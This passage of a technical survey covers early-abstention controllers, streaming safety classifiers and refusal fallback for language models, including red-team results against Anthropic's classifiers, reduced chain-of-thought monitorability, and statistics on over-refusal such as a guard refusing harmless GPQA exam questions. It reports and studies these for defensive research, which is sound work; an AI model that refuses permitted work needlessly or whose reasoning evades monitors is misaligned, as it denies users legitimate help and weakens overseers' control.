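| Response | V at token 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Correct |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 | Correct |
| C | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.25 | Wrong |
| D | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Wrong |

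With a fallback reward of F = 0.4, response C passes the checks at 0, 100 and 200 tokens. At 300 tokens its value has fallen to 0.35, so the controller abandons it and saves the last 200 tokens. Other values of F give different results. Selective accuracy, in the fourth column, is the share of answered questions that the model gets right.

| F | Abandoned | Questions answered | Selective accuracy | Tokens saved |
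|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | D at 300 | 3 of 4 | 67% | 10% |
| 0.4 | C at 300, D at 100 | 2 of 4 | 100% | 30% |
| 0.5 | B and C at 200, D at 100 | 1 of 4 | 100% | 50% |

Raising F increases the savings, and selective accuracy rises or stays the same. However, the model answers fewer questions, including some it would have got right, such as question B. Davidov and colleagues write that a lower fallback reward gives higher selective accuracy, but both their experiments and the example show the opposite.

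### What the theory guarantees

If the controller uses the true value function, the rule yields at least as much expected reward as never abstaining, for any controlled model. It yields more if the model can reach a point where V is below F. The rule also does at least as well as an abstention decision based on the question alone.

The comparison with a controller that checks once, at a fixed token k, is less favourable. The fixed check can win when a response falls below F before token k and then recovers. Davidov and colleagues show that the fixed check's advantage is at most

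E[ 1{τ < k} · max(0, V_{k−1} − F) ]

where τ is the point at which the value-threshold rule abstains, and V_{k−1} is the value the response would have reached just before token k. They call this quantity the recovery surplus. In the example with F = 0.5, a single check at token 300 would keep B and abandon C and D, for an average reward of 0.75. The value-threshold rule has already abandoned B by then and averages 0.625.

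Because this formula doesn't penalize tokens, a controller with a perfect value function could do even better by waiting until the model had written its whole answer before deciding whether to abstain. The reason to abstain earlier is to save computation, which an operator has to weigh separately.

Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is optimal among all policies that can abstain, provided that β = 0 and the controlled model already earns the highest possible reward. This result has little practical use. According to their proof, a model that earns the highest possible reward always finds a correct answer if one exists within the length limit, so the controller would have no reason to give up on an ordinary question.

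### Estimating the value

The true value function is unknown, so Davidov and colleagues train a probe to estimate it:

1. The controlled model writes complete responses to training questions, and an answer key shows which are correct.
2. Every token position in a response gets the same label, 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. A small two-layer network learns to predict this label from the hidden state of the model's last layer at each position.

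The training loss for each position is −r · log V̂ − (1 − r) · log(1 − V̂), where V̂ is the probe's output and r is 1 if the response's final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If 30 out of 100 responses with similar hidden states end correctly, the loss is lowest when the probe outputs 0.3. A position where the model has the right answer is still labeled 0 if the final answer is wrong, whereas some stopping probes use labels for whether the answer at that position is correct.

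The operator can choose the share of questions to abandon and find the matching threshold on held-out questions. The share actually abandoned was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. This method uses only the probe's ranking of responses, so it works even if the probe's outputs aren't accurate probabilities. Setting the threshold equal to F does require accurate probabilities, and Davidov and colleagues found some miscalibration in every setting.

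### How well it worked

The experiments used two open-weight models, Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on GSM8K and olympiad-level mathematics. Each alternative in the table decides only once, either before generation or at token 100. The results are for the olympiad problems, with each controller abandoning 90% of them:

| Model | Accuracy, no abstention | Selective accuracy, value threshold | Best check before generation | Best check at token 100 |
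|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 64% | 34% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 91% | 69% | 75% |

The rule was clearly better than the alternatives at picking out the questions a model would answer correctly. But Phi-3-mini answered only a tenth of the questions and got 64% of those right, which is 6.4% of all questions, so it lost well over half of the correct answers it would otherwise have given. Qwen2.5-Math kept about 9 of its 43 correct answers per 100 questions. Losses this large are acceptable only if the fallback can handle most of the questions.

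Abstaining less often still loses some correct answers. On GSM8K, abandoning 10% of questions raised selective accuracy from 87–88% to 92%. The share of all questions answered correctly fell by four or five percentage points, to 83%, so the model would have answered nearly half of the abandoned questions correctly. At the same 10% rate, across both benchmarks, the rule saved 63–86% as many tokens as a probe that decided before generation. Such a probe saves the entire response each time it abstains, so if the abandoned responses were of average length, the rule saved only about 6–9% of all tokens.

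When Davidov and colleagues trained the probe on GSM8K, it performed almost as well on the olympiad problems as a probe trained on those problems. They also trained a probe to predict toxic text. Using it to abandon 30% of 500 sentence openings left no toxic completions, while the best alternative required abandoning 60%. A language model judged toxicity, and each completion was only about a sentence long.

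### Questions that have no answer

A question may also be impossible to answer because information is missing. One GSM8K problem asks how much Janet earns from selling duck eggs. Without the number of eggs and the price, a model can't work out the answer, however long it reasons.

Models often detect that a question lacks necessary information but answer it anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes how they repeatedly return to the missing premise, try out guesses, and go back and forth between answering and abstaining. It proposes having the model judge whether the question is answerable before trying to solve it.

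Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use hesitation as a signal. They collected traces from four models on 200 GSM8K questions, both in full and cut down to the final question. A classifier found the phrases that best separated the two sets of traces. Xie and colleagues kept 102 that express impossibility, speculation or missing information, such as "cannot determine" and "missing information". They left out "maybe" and "wait", which are common in ordinary reasoning and didn't consistently help in tests.

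Both of their stopping rules count these phrases and check the count every 250 tokens. The rules need calibration traces only from answerable questions, so the operator doesn't have to guess how users will phrase impossible ones.

**The renewal rule** treats the phrases as events that arrive at random intervals. From the calibration traces it takes the mean gap between phrases, μ, and the variance of the gaps, σ². At token t, with N phrases so far, it computes

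Z = (N − t/μ) / √(t · σ² / μ³)

and stops the reasoning when Z is too high for chance to explain. Suppose that phrases normally appear every 200 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 200. At token 1,000 the rule expects five phrases, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the false-alarm target is 5% and the rule allows for eight checks, Z must exceed 2.49, so it takes 11 phrases to stop the trace. The formula assumes independent gaps, which is only an approximation for written reasoning.

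**The maxwise rule** uses the density of the phrases:

u = number of phrases so far / number of tokens so far

The method records the highest density that each calibration trace reaches at any check, then sets the threshold near the 95th percentile of these maxima. With 200 calibration traces, the threshold is the 191st smallest. Taking the maximum over the whole trace accounts for the repeated checks. If new answerable questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, the rule will stop at most 5% of them.

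Xie and colleagues calibrated both rules on GSM8K and tested them on 12 open-weight models. For comparison, they included a length rule that stops any trace longer than about 95% of the calibration traces. Each cell below gives the false-alarm rate on answerable questions, followed by the detection rate on ill-posed ones.

| Benchmark | Length | Renewal | Maxwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-MC (GSM8K with one quantity removed) | 4.5% / 32.2% | 3.8% / 69.8% | 5.4% / 70.9% |
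| UMWP (elementary word problems) | 0.6% / 8.6% | 2.9% / 46.8% | 5.5% / 48.7% |
| MiP (MATH-500 with premises missing) | 20.7% / 61.5% | 1.1% / 71.2% | 3.2% / 73.4% |
| MMLU, mathematics | 12.9% / 39.9% | 0.8% / 66.4% | 2.6% / 75.3% |
| GPQA | 42.4% / 32.1% | 1.4% / 24.9% | 2.6% / 32.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, non-mathematical | 23.7% / 10.9% | 4.8% / 24.6% | 6.0% / 31.3% |

On the four mathematics benchmarks, the two phrase-based rules saved 38–70% of the tokens on ill-posed questions. Without a controller, the models abstained on at most 9% of these questions, and a prompt telling them to point out unreasonable problems raised this to at most 15.5%. Detection was lower on UMWP because many traces ended before the first check at 250 tokens.

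The weaker results in science have a different cause. Removing the context doesn't always make a science question unanswerable. When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 Pro to review 50 of the altered GPQA questions, it classified 43 as unanswerable. The maxwise rule detected 36.2% of those, compared with 31.2% of all 50, so the answerable questions explain only part of the gap. The models may also express doubt differently in science, or not at all, in which case a rule that reads only the text cannot detect it.

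A probe on the hidden states can detect more ill-posed questions than the maxwise rule, but it was less reliable outside its training data. For Qwen3-14B on the mathematics part of MMLU, a linear probe stopped 95.5% of the ill-posed questions but also 40.6% of the answerable ones. The maxwise rule stopped 86.5% of the ill-posed questions and 6.0% of the answerable ones.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when ill-posed questions are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 questions are ill-posed and the maxwise rule performs as it did on MMLU. It would stop about 15 of them, along with 26 answerable questions, so most of its stops would be mistakes. How much a mistaken stop harms the user depends on the fallback. An unnecessary request for clarification does less harm than a response that gives no help. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) favors asking for the missing premise, or giving an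 answer that states what it depends on, over a generic refusal.

### Why length is a poor signal

The length rule relies on a model writing more when a question has no answer. On GPQA it stopped a larger share of the answerable questions than of the ill-posed ones, so it did worse than stopping at random. GSM8K traces are a poor guide to how long a graduate-level science question should take, and removing most of a question may leave the model with less to reason about. On UMWP, by contrast, the traces were so short that few reached the limit.

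Wrong traces tend to be longer than correct ones. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues examined how this happens in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026). They split the model's traces on AMC and AIME problems into paragraphs and used Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, to mark each paragraph that introduced an error serious enough to prevent a correct answer. More than 85% of the points where valid reasoning turned invalid fell in the first 30% of the trace. The model usually kept writing after that, with each paragraph following sensibly from the mistaken one before it.

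The 85% figure probably exaggerates how early the errors occur. A mistake in paragraph 20 falls in the first 30% of the trace if the model writes 100 paragraphs, but not if it stops at 40. Failing traces keep growing, so their errors look early as a fraction of the total. Difficulty may also explain part of the difference in length, since harder problems tend to produce both longer traces and more mistakes.

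Because of the growth, a controller can often save a lot of computation by stopping a trace that has gone wrong. But a long trace hasn't necessarily gone wrong, and by the time its length is suspicious, the model has already generated most of the tokens.

The content of a trace may give an earlier warning. *AbductionBench* (2026), which tests how well models infer explanations from evidence, found that wrong traces had more unresolved contradictions than correct ones from the first steps. Hedging is a less dependable sign. After controlling for length, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found significantly more hedging words in wrong traces on one set of tasks but no significant difference on another.

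### Hard problems that are solved late

The main danger of abstaining is giving up on a trace that would have recovered. For example, *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found backtracking in 93–96% of correct traces on AIME problems and over 99% of wrong ones, so a controller that abstained whenever the model backtracked would lose nearly every correct answer.

To test whether failed traces could have succeeded, Zhu and colleagues returned to the last valid paragraph before the error and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the correct answer. Because these continuations started before the error, they don't show that the model would have recovered after making it. The result therefore supports going back and trying again more than it supports letting a failing trace run on.

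The GUARD method tries short alternative continuations when the model's uncertainty rises. Once the model has used 80% of its 10,000-token budget, GUARD replaces the next "Wait" with the end-of-thinking marker and takes the model's answer. Without this step, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over eight benchmarks fell from 59.8% to 53.0%. Some of these long traces evidently contained a usable answer, which a controller that abstained on long traces would have discarded.

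For some puzzles, a program can check whether a correct solution is still reachable from a given state of the reasoning. *ARBOR* (2026) calls a state dead if no correct solution is reachable, and counts it as a failure when a model abandons a line of reasoning that could still succeed. On ordinary questions, a controller has only an estimated probability that the response will end correctly. If that estimate is accurate and the controller gives up at 0.4, about 40% of the responses it abandons at that point would have ended correctly. The rule allows these losses by design, and they are worthwhile only if the fallback is as good as the value of F implies.

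Davidov and colleagues suggest letting F vary with the state of the response, so that the controller is slower to abandon a problem the model has nearly solved. The controller could also require several low readings in a row, which would have saved response B in the example but let C and D run longer. Both models in their experiments write fairly short solutions. Reasoning models that revise their work over thousands of tokens have more chances to recover, so the rule could lose more correct answers on them than these results suggest.

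## Refusing part-way: safety classifiers that watch the text as it is generated

Timing matters more when a controller refuses than when it abstains. Most products stream the reply to the user as the model writes it, so a late refusal comes after the user has seen harmful text, whereas a late abstention only wastes tokens.

Checking the whole reply before showing any of it would prevent this, but users would wait longer for every answer. Developers therefore use streaming classifiers, also called guards, which score the reply as it is generated. A partial reply can be hard to judge. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a reply that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a detailed procedure. If a guard stops replies at those words, it will cut off legitimate answers, but if it waits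 until it is certain, it may let part of a procedure through.

### Labels for a whole exchange, decisions at every token

The usual training data makes the problem worse, because its labels mark an entire exchange as harmful or harmless, while the guard has to give a score at every token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two exchanges that share a harmless beginning, only one of which goes on to something harmful. If every token takes the label of its exchange, the shared beginning is labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other. A guard trained in the standard way would learn to give this harmless beginning a 50% chance of being harmful.

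One solution is to find the point where the harm starts. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an automatic method for doing this:

1. Take the reply up to a given token and have several language models write continuations.
2. Classify each completed reply with a guard that reads whole replies. The token meets the first condition if at least 85% of the completions are unsafe or controversial.
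3. Show a larger model the same partial reply, without any continuation, and ask whether it is already unsafe.
4. Mark the first token that meets both conditions. It and every later token receive the label of the whole reply, and every earlier token counts as safe.

The third step is there because language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. Without it, the guard would learn to flag text that often leads to harm instead of text that is itself harmful.

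The resulting guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, has public weights and comes in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It has two sets of output layers, one that classifies the user's prompt and one that classifies each token of the reply. Both give a category and one of three levels: safe, controversial or unsafe. An operator can treat "controversial" as either safe or unsafe without retraining.

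Whether "controversial" counts as unsafe can matter more than the size of the model. The 8-billion-parameter version that reads complete texts scored 91.4 on the Aegis prompts when "controversial" counted as unsafe, and 76.0 when it counted as safe. On OpenAI's moderation data, the scores were 68.8 and 81.3 respectively. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught, on a scale up to 100. The two datasets label borderline texts differently, so neither setting does well on both.

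Deciding early can also make a classifier less accurate. In figures that Lenin and colleagues collected, the streaming versions of Qwen3Guard scored 2.5 to 3.1 points lower across six English benchmarks of replies than the versions of the same size that read the complete reply.

### A guard that reacted to the prompt

HaloGuard 2.0 is a smaller streaming guard with 0.8 billion parameters and public weights. Its training data also marks where each harmful passage begins, and tokens near that point count up to five times as much as others during training, to teach the guard when to flag a reply. But in the first training set, 97.8% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the guard could score well by reacting to the prompt and largely ignoring the reply.

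Lenin and colleagues tested for this with 332 pairs of replies. Each pair contained a safe reply and a reply to the same prompt that turned harmful part-way through.

| The first version of the guard fired on | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The harmful reply only (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both replies | 45.8% |
| Neither reply | 40.4% |
| The safe reply only | 0% |

On the harmful replies, the median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began. Lenin and colleagues conclude that the guard based its output on the prompt. The prompt clearly had more influence than the reply, but their conclusion is slightly too strong. The guard separated 13.9% of the pairs, always in the right direction, and it could not have separated any without using the replies.

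The obvious fixes did not work well. Relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe halved the false alarms, but the share of harmful replies caught fell by 17 percentage points because the guard began to treat whole topics as safe. An early set of matched pairs raised accuracy on the pair test from 13.9% to 88%, but raised the average F1 score on the six benchmarks by only 0.16. Different models had written the safe and unsafe replies in that set, so the guard may have learned to recognise their writing styles.

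The final corrective set contains 106,043 replies. The same model wrote both replies in each pair, and about half of the unsafe replies begin with a safe passage. A guard trained further on this kind of data became better at catching harm that starts in the middle of a reply, but worse on the standard benchmarks. Lenin and colleagues therefore averaged the weights of the first and corrected versions and released the resulting model. Averaging raised the benchmark score from 72.8 to 83.6 and removed 38% of the false alarms.

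The averaging lost much of the improvement in timing. In an earlier round of training, the averaged model detected 47.6% of the harm that began mid-reply, compared with 72.6% for the corrected model alone. An operator who mainly wants to stop harmful text early might prefer the corrected model, despite its lower benchmark score.

On the benchmarks, the released guard raised an alarm on 14.3% of the safe replies and missed 19.5% of the unsafe ones. These figures come from the developer and may be optimistic. When Lenin and colleagues chose the thresholds on one half of each benchmark and tested on the other, the score fell only slightly, to 83.3. However, they had also based new training examples on the first version's mistakes on these benchmarks, and splitting the data does not correct for that.

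The guard stops the reply if a single token has a probability of harm of at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row reach 0.70. Its ability to fire after only one or two tokens is worth copying. Rules that need a long run of high scores do well on benchmarks, where harmful replies tend to be long, but they cannot catch a harmful answer of one to three tokens.

### Checking an alarm before acting on it

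A guard that reads the reply can still flag it too soon. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "how to overdose", a phrase that a guard may block at the last word even if the text is about preventing overdoses. When the guard in this system flags the text, a second version of the same small model predicts the rest of the reply in outline, reasons about the whole reply, and gives its own verdict. Generation continues during this check, and the system blocks the reply only if the second verdict is also "unsafe".

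The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the controlled model. The last column averages four benchmarks of harmless requests about sensitive topics.

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion parameters | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | 24.0% | 11.4% |
| FreoStream without the second check | 12.0% | 28.7% |
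| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The second check removed about three-quarters of the unnecessary refusals and let through only half a percentage point more attacks. It runs only after the first guard raises an alarm, so it could not have reduced the number of attacks that got through. That reduction came from additional training of the first guard. With DeepSeek-R1 as the controlled model, unnecessary refusals fell less, from 19.4% for the small Qwen guard to 9.4%.

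Running the check in parallel keeps the delay small, but text keeps arriving while the second model reasons for up to 1,024 tokens. Unless the application holds back some of the output, a correct alarm may come too late. The refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see, because these benchmarks consist of requests chosen to confuse a guard.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses a check that takes little compute, followed by a more thorough one if the first raises an alarm. Its classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed, which its researchers use to generate training examples. The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

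An earlier version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the request, because some replies look harmless unless the request is known. The change made the system harder to defeat but required about 50% more computation, so they looked for a way to screen ordinary traffic with less.

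Cunningham and colleagues settled on a linear probe that reads the controlled model's hidden states from every layer. At each token t, the probe produces a logit z_t, the raw score before it is converted to a probability. They estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token for a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Two changes to the training make the probe suitable for streaming. It first averages the logits over a window of 16 tokens:

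m_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose that one token has a logit of 10 and the other 15 have logits of −4. The high logit alone corresponds to a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −3.1, or about 4%, so one odd token does not stop the reply. Averaging also delays detection. If the logits jump from −4 to 4 and stay there, the average takes nine tokens to pass 50%. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number between tokens.

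The training loss then gives more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

loss = Σ w_t · ℓ(y, m_t)

w_t = exp(m_t / τ) / Σ exp(m_s / τ)

y is the label of the whole exchange, and ℓ is the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigned to the correct label. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

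For example, suppose an exchange with a harmless beginning has three positions, with averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3. The probe in effect classifies the first two as harmless and the last as harmful.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, equal weights heavily penalise the probe for correctly calling the beginning harmless. The new weights almost remove this penalty. If the exchange is harmless, they triple the penalty for the false alarm at the end. That suits a controller that stops the reply the first time its score gets too high.

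Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to defeat earlier safeguards. Averaging and weighting each helped, and using both worked best. The probe did almost as well as a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

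The production system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines them as follows:

1. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes.
2. If its score stays below a threshold, nothing else happens.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the Haiku-based classifier reads the request and the reply so far.
4. The software computes 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier and refuses if the result is too high.

The probe can be oversensitive because it only escalates exchanges rather than refusing them itself. For a month from 1 December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without affecting the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. A probe that refused on its own at the same threshold would therefore have refused about 110 times as often.

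### What the flag rates mean

Sharma and colleagues (2025) had reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first version of the system, or 3,800 refusals per million exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, presents the new rate as an 87% drop. But the comparison is not like for like. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their own implementation of the older design, and it refused far less often than 0.38%:

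| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Refusals per million | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 730 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 380 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8% | 360 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Production system with the probe | 3.5% | 500 | 1 in 198,000 |

Measured this way, refusals fell by about a third, and the production system refuses more often than the exchange classifier it replaced. The main gain is that it needs about one-fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation. Some of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, not from the probe. Anthropic estimates the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

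Determined testers found ways past every version. The last column suggests the newer systems are harder to defeat than the older design, but counts of one and two weaknesses are too small to rank the newer systems against each other.

A refusal rate does not show how many refusals were mistakes. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as the rate on harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all production queries refused. The difference between these two rates depends on how many exchanges are harmful, which nobody outside the company knows. The table below covers several possible values, assuming the system catches 90% of harmful exchanges.

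| Harmful exchanges per million (assumed) | Correct refusals | False refusals | Share of refusals that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 82% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |

If harmful requests are as rare as in the first row, almost every refusal is a mistake, even though fewer than one harmless exchange in 2,000 is refused. Operators should therefore not treat a single flag as evidence that a user meant harm. At this rate, lowering the threshold could catch at most one more harmful exchange per million and might add hundreds of false refusals.

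### What a cheap first stage can miss

In *PGuard* (2026), a group at Alibaba built a similar guard for several open-weight Qwen models. The guard combines hidden states from selected layers and can carry a running summary of earlier tokens. Running the guard on a model with 122 billion parameters reduced the tokens generated per second by 0.8–2.3%.

The group also tried it as the first stage of a cascade, with a reasoning model reviewing the flagged replies. On harmless instruction data, the share of replies blocked fell from 0.215% to 0.056%. On a set of attacks, the average score rose from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely because of fewer false alarms. In both this cascade and Anthropic's system, the second stage reviews only flagged replies, so it cannot catch harmful ones that the first stage misses. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for flagging.

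Of the unsafe replies PGuard caught, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of their tokens. But Lenin and colleagues found that harmful replies in typical datasets are nearly always harmful from the start, which makes early detection easier there than in conversations that drift. PGuard may also raise some early alarms because of the prompt rather than the reply, especially in the variant whose running summary starts from the user's request. Testing it on matched pairs like those for HaloGuard would show how many.

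The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the traffic and on what the guard is meant to catch. PGuard flagged 4.4–5.4% of the replies in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. WildChat was used as harmless traffic, but some of its conversations probably deserve a flag. PGuard also covers many kinds of harm, from general content safety to cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic's 0.05% is for a system that covers a few kinds of weapons. The two rates are therefore weak evidence about which guard is better.

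### What follows a refusal in Claude

Once a classifier has stopped a reply, the product's software has to handle the refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents how this worked for six Claude models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. A refusal can arrive before any output or in the middle of a reply. It is returned as a successful response with the stop reason "refusal", so monitoring that only counts errors will not detect it, and developers have to log refusals separately.

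The response normally names one of five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Charged if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with cyberattacks, such as malware | No |
| bio | Help with biological harm | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Yes |
| general_harms | Other breaches of the usage policy | No |

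Only some of these categories concern safety in the usual sense. The ban on helping competitors, for example, comes from Anthropic's commercial terms. Anthropic uses the charges to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards, and applies them where it measures few false alarms. This suggests that false alarms are more common in the cyber and general categories. If a refusal comes in the middle of a reply, Anthropic bills the user for the input and the output written so far, whatever the category.

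A developer can have the refused request sent automatically to another Claude model. By default, Anthropic chooses the fallback according to the category, and for some categories, including reasoning extraction, it recommends none. The developer can also name up to three models, which the software tries in order. This works as a safety measure because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability. A less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one has to refuse.

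If a reply is interrupted while streaming, the fallback model continues from the text already written. If the reply isn't being streamed, the software discards that text and the fallback model starts again. Starting again is cleaner, because a model that continues an interrupted reply may have to build on the passage that triggered the classifier. Anthropic advises developers to discard partial output after a refusal, but with streaming the user may already have read it.

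After a conversation has fallen back once, later requests with the fallback enabled go straight to the model that answered, which Anthropic calls sticky routing. This lasts about an hour, but developers cannot rely on it because the software may try the original model again at any time. Sticky routing avoids repeating the same refusal at every turn, but it can also prolong a mistake. If a false alarm occurs at turn 3 of a 20-turn conversation, the weaker model may answer the remaining 17 turns as well, though this would count as only one error in the refusal rate per exchange.

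If the fallback model is overloaded, the user receives the original refusal. Requests that an agent sends from inside a tool need their own fallback setting. Without it, the application loses the fallback in the middle of a task.

### How refusals changed the test results of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards added. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, described how these safeguards interfered with independent tests. Evaluators could either let Claude Opus 4.8 answer the refused questions or count each refusal as a failure.

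On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the company Vals AI reported 93.18% accuracy with the fallback and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved the model from second place to 94th. The difference implies that the classifiers refused at least 37% of the questions, about 75 out of 198, which Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. These are exam questions with no harmful purpose. On Vals AI's overall index, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

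Claude Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects than the system Cunningham and colleagues tested, so the 37% does not contradict their rate of 0.05%. But it shows that an average over all traffic reveals little about how often specialists are refused. Biologists send a small share of the requests, so a biologist could meet refusals constantly while the overall rate stays close to zero.

Other evaluators found smaller effects. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of tasks and included the fallback answers in its score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the classifiers stopped about 35% of tasks, some after work had begun. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Claude Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the switch, since the diverted tasks may also have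 been harder.

Counting the fallback answers in the score estimates what a user with the fallback enabled would get, while leaving them out comes closer to measuring the model itself. Neither score measures what the model could do without its classifiers, and both can change when Anthropic adjusts a threshold. Evaluators should therefore report the refusal rate for each subject next to the score. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, evaluators had to search separate logs to find out which model had answered.

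### Watching the reasoning

A controller for a reasoning model could read the reasoning trace and act before the reply begins. SafeThink, by Ghosal and colleagues, reads the trace to steer the model back when a reasoning step is unsafe. A refusing controller would instead use the same signal to end generation, so that nothing harmful reaches the user.

Reasoning traces are harder to classify than final replies. A model may discuss a harmful request for several hundred tokens, name the dangerous details, and then decline. Lenin and colleagues give this as a reason not to use HaloGuard 2.0 on reasoning, because they trained it only on final replies. A guard that treats every mention of harm in a trace as harmful would stop the model before it refuses.

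The designer therefore has to choose, much as with a stopping probe, whether the label describes harmful content in the trace itself or an unsafe final reply. The second is closer to what matters if users never see the trace, and it resembles the value function of Davidov and colleagues, who also trained a probe to predict toxic completions. But a controller that acts on predictions will sometimes stop a trace that would have ended in a safe answer, and because that answer is never generated, no one will see that the prediction was wrong.

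The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses the first kind of label. Qwen3Guard's training data includes traces from several open reasoning models, and its test set contains traces and replies labelled by human annotators. The 4-billion-parameter version that reads complete texts reached an F1 score of 84.0 on this set, a modest lead over seven guards from other developers, which scored between 59.3 and 81.1. Because the test used complete traces, it does not show how well a guard would do half-way through one.

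Access to the reasoning trace is another obstacle, as it is for stopping rules that read the trace. Anthropic offers summaries of Claude's reasoning, and its classifiers may block a request for Claude to write the reasoning out in full. A summary may leave out a step that the monitor needs, and a customer cannot check whether it has. In practice, only the developer can run this kind of controller on a closed model.

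Monitoring also assumes that the written reasoning reflects what the model is going to do. Boppana and colleagues' work on performative reasoning showed that a probe can decode the model's answer well before the text gives it. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports reduced monitorability of the chain of thought (the reasoning trace). If that continues in later models, a controller that reads traces will catch less, and its alarm rate will fall just as it would if the model had become safer.

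Probing the model's hidden states is a partial alternative, because a probe does not depend on how the model words its reasoning. Anthropic argues that internal representations are also much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the output. The tests of its production system don't settle this, because the testers attacked the probe and the separate classifier together. Probes are also still trained on labels from people or classifiers reading text.

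## Setting the threshold so that the error rate is bounded

Almost every controller described so far compares a score with a threshold, but an operator can rarely tell from the score alone where to set the threshold. A confidence of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of the answers accepted at that level are right. Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, found that the threshold needed for a given error rate varies substantially from one signal to another. An operator can instead choose a maximum error rate and use labelled examples to find a threshold that keeps the controller within it.

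### Why tuning by eye understates the error

If an operator tries many thresholds on a calibration set and keeps the most aggressive one whose error rate looks acceptable, the true error rate can still exceed the limit. Suppose the operator has 99 calibration questions and wants a lost-correct risk of at most 5%. A threshold that loses four correct answers has a measured risk of 4.0%, which is within the limit. But a threshold with a true risk of just over 5% would lose four or fewer about 44% of the time, and one with a true risk of 8% would do so about 9% of the time.

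Trying many thresholds makes the chosen one more likely to exceed the target risk on new questions, because it may have done well on the test questions by chance. Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, using 50 problems to choose each threshold and repeating the choice on 40 random splits. Without a correction for the small sample, the average risk on the other problems stayed within the target, but many individual runs exceeded it, which matters because an operator gets only one run.

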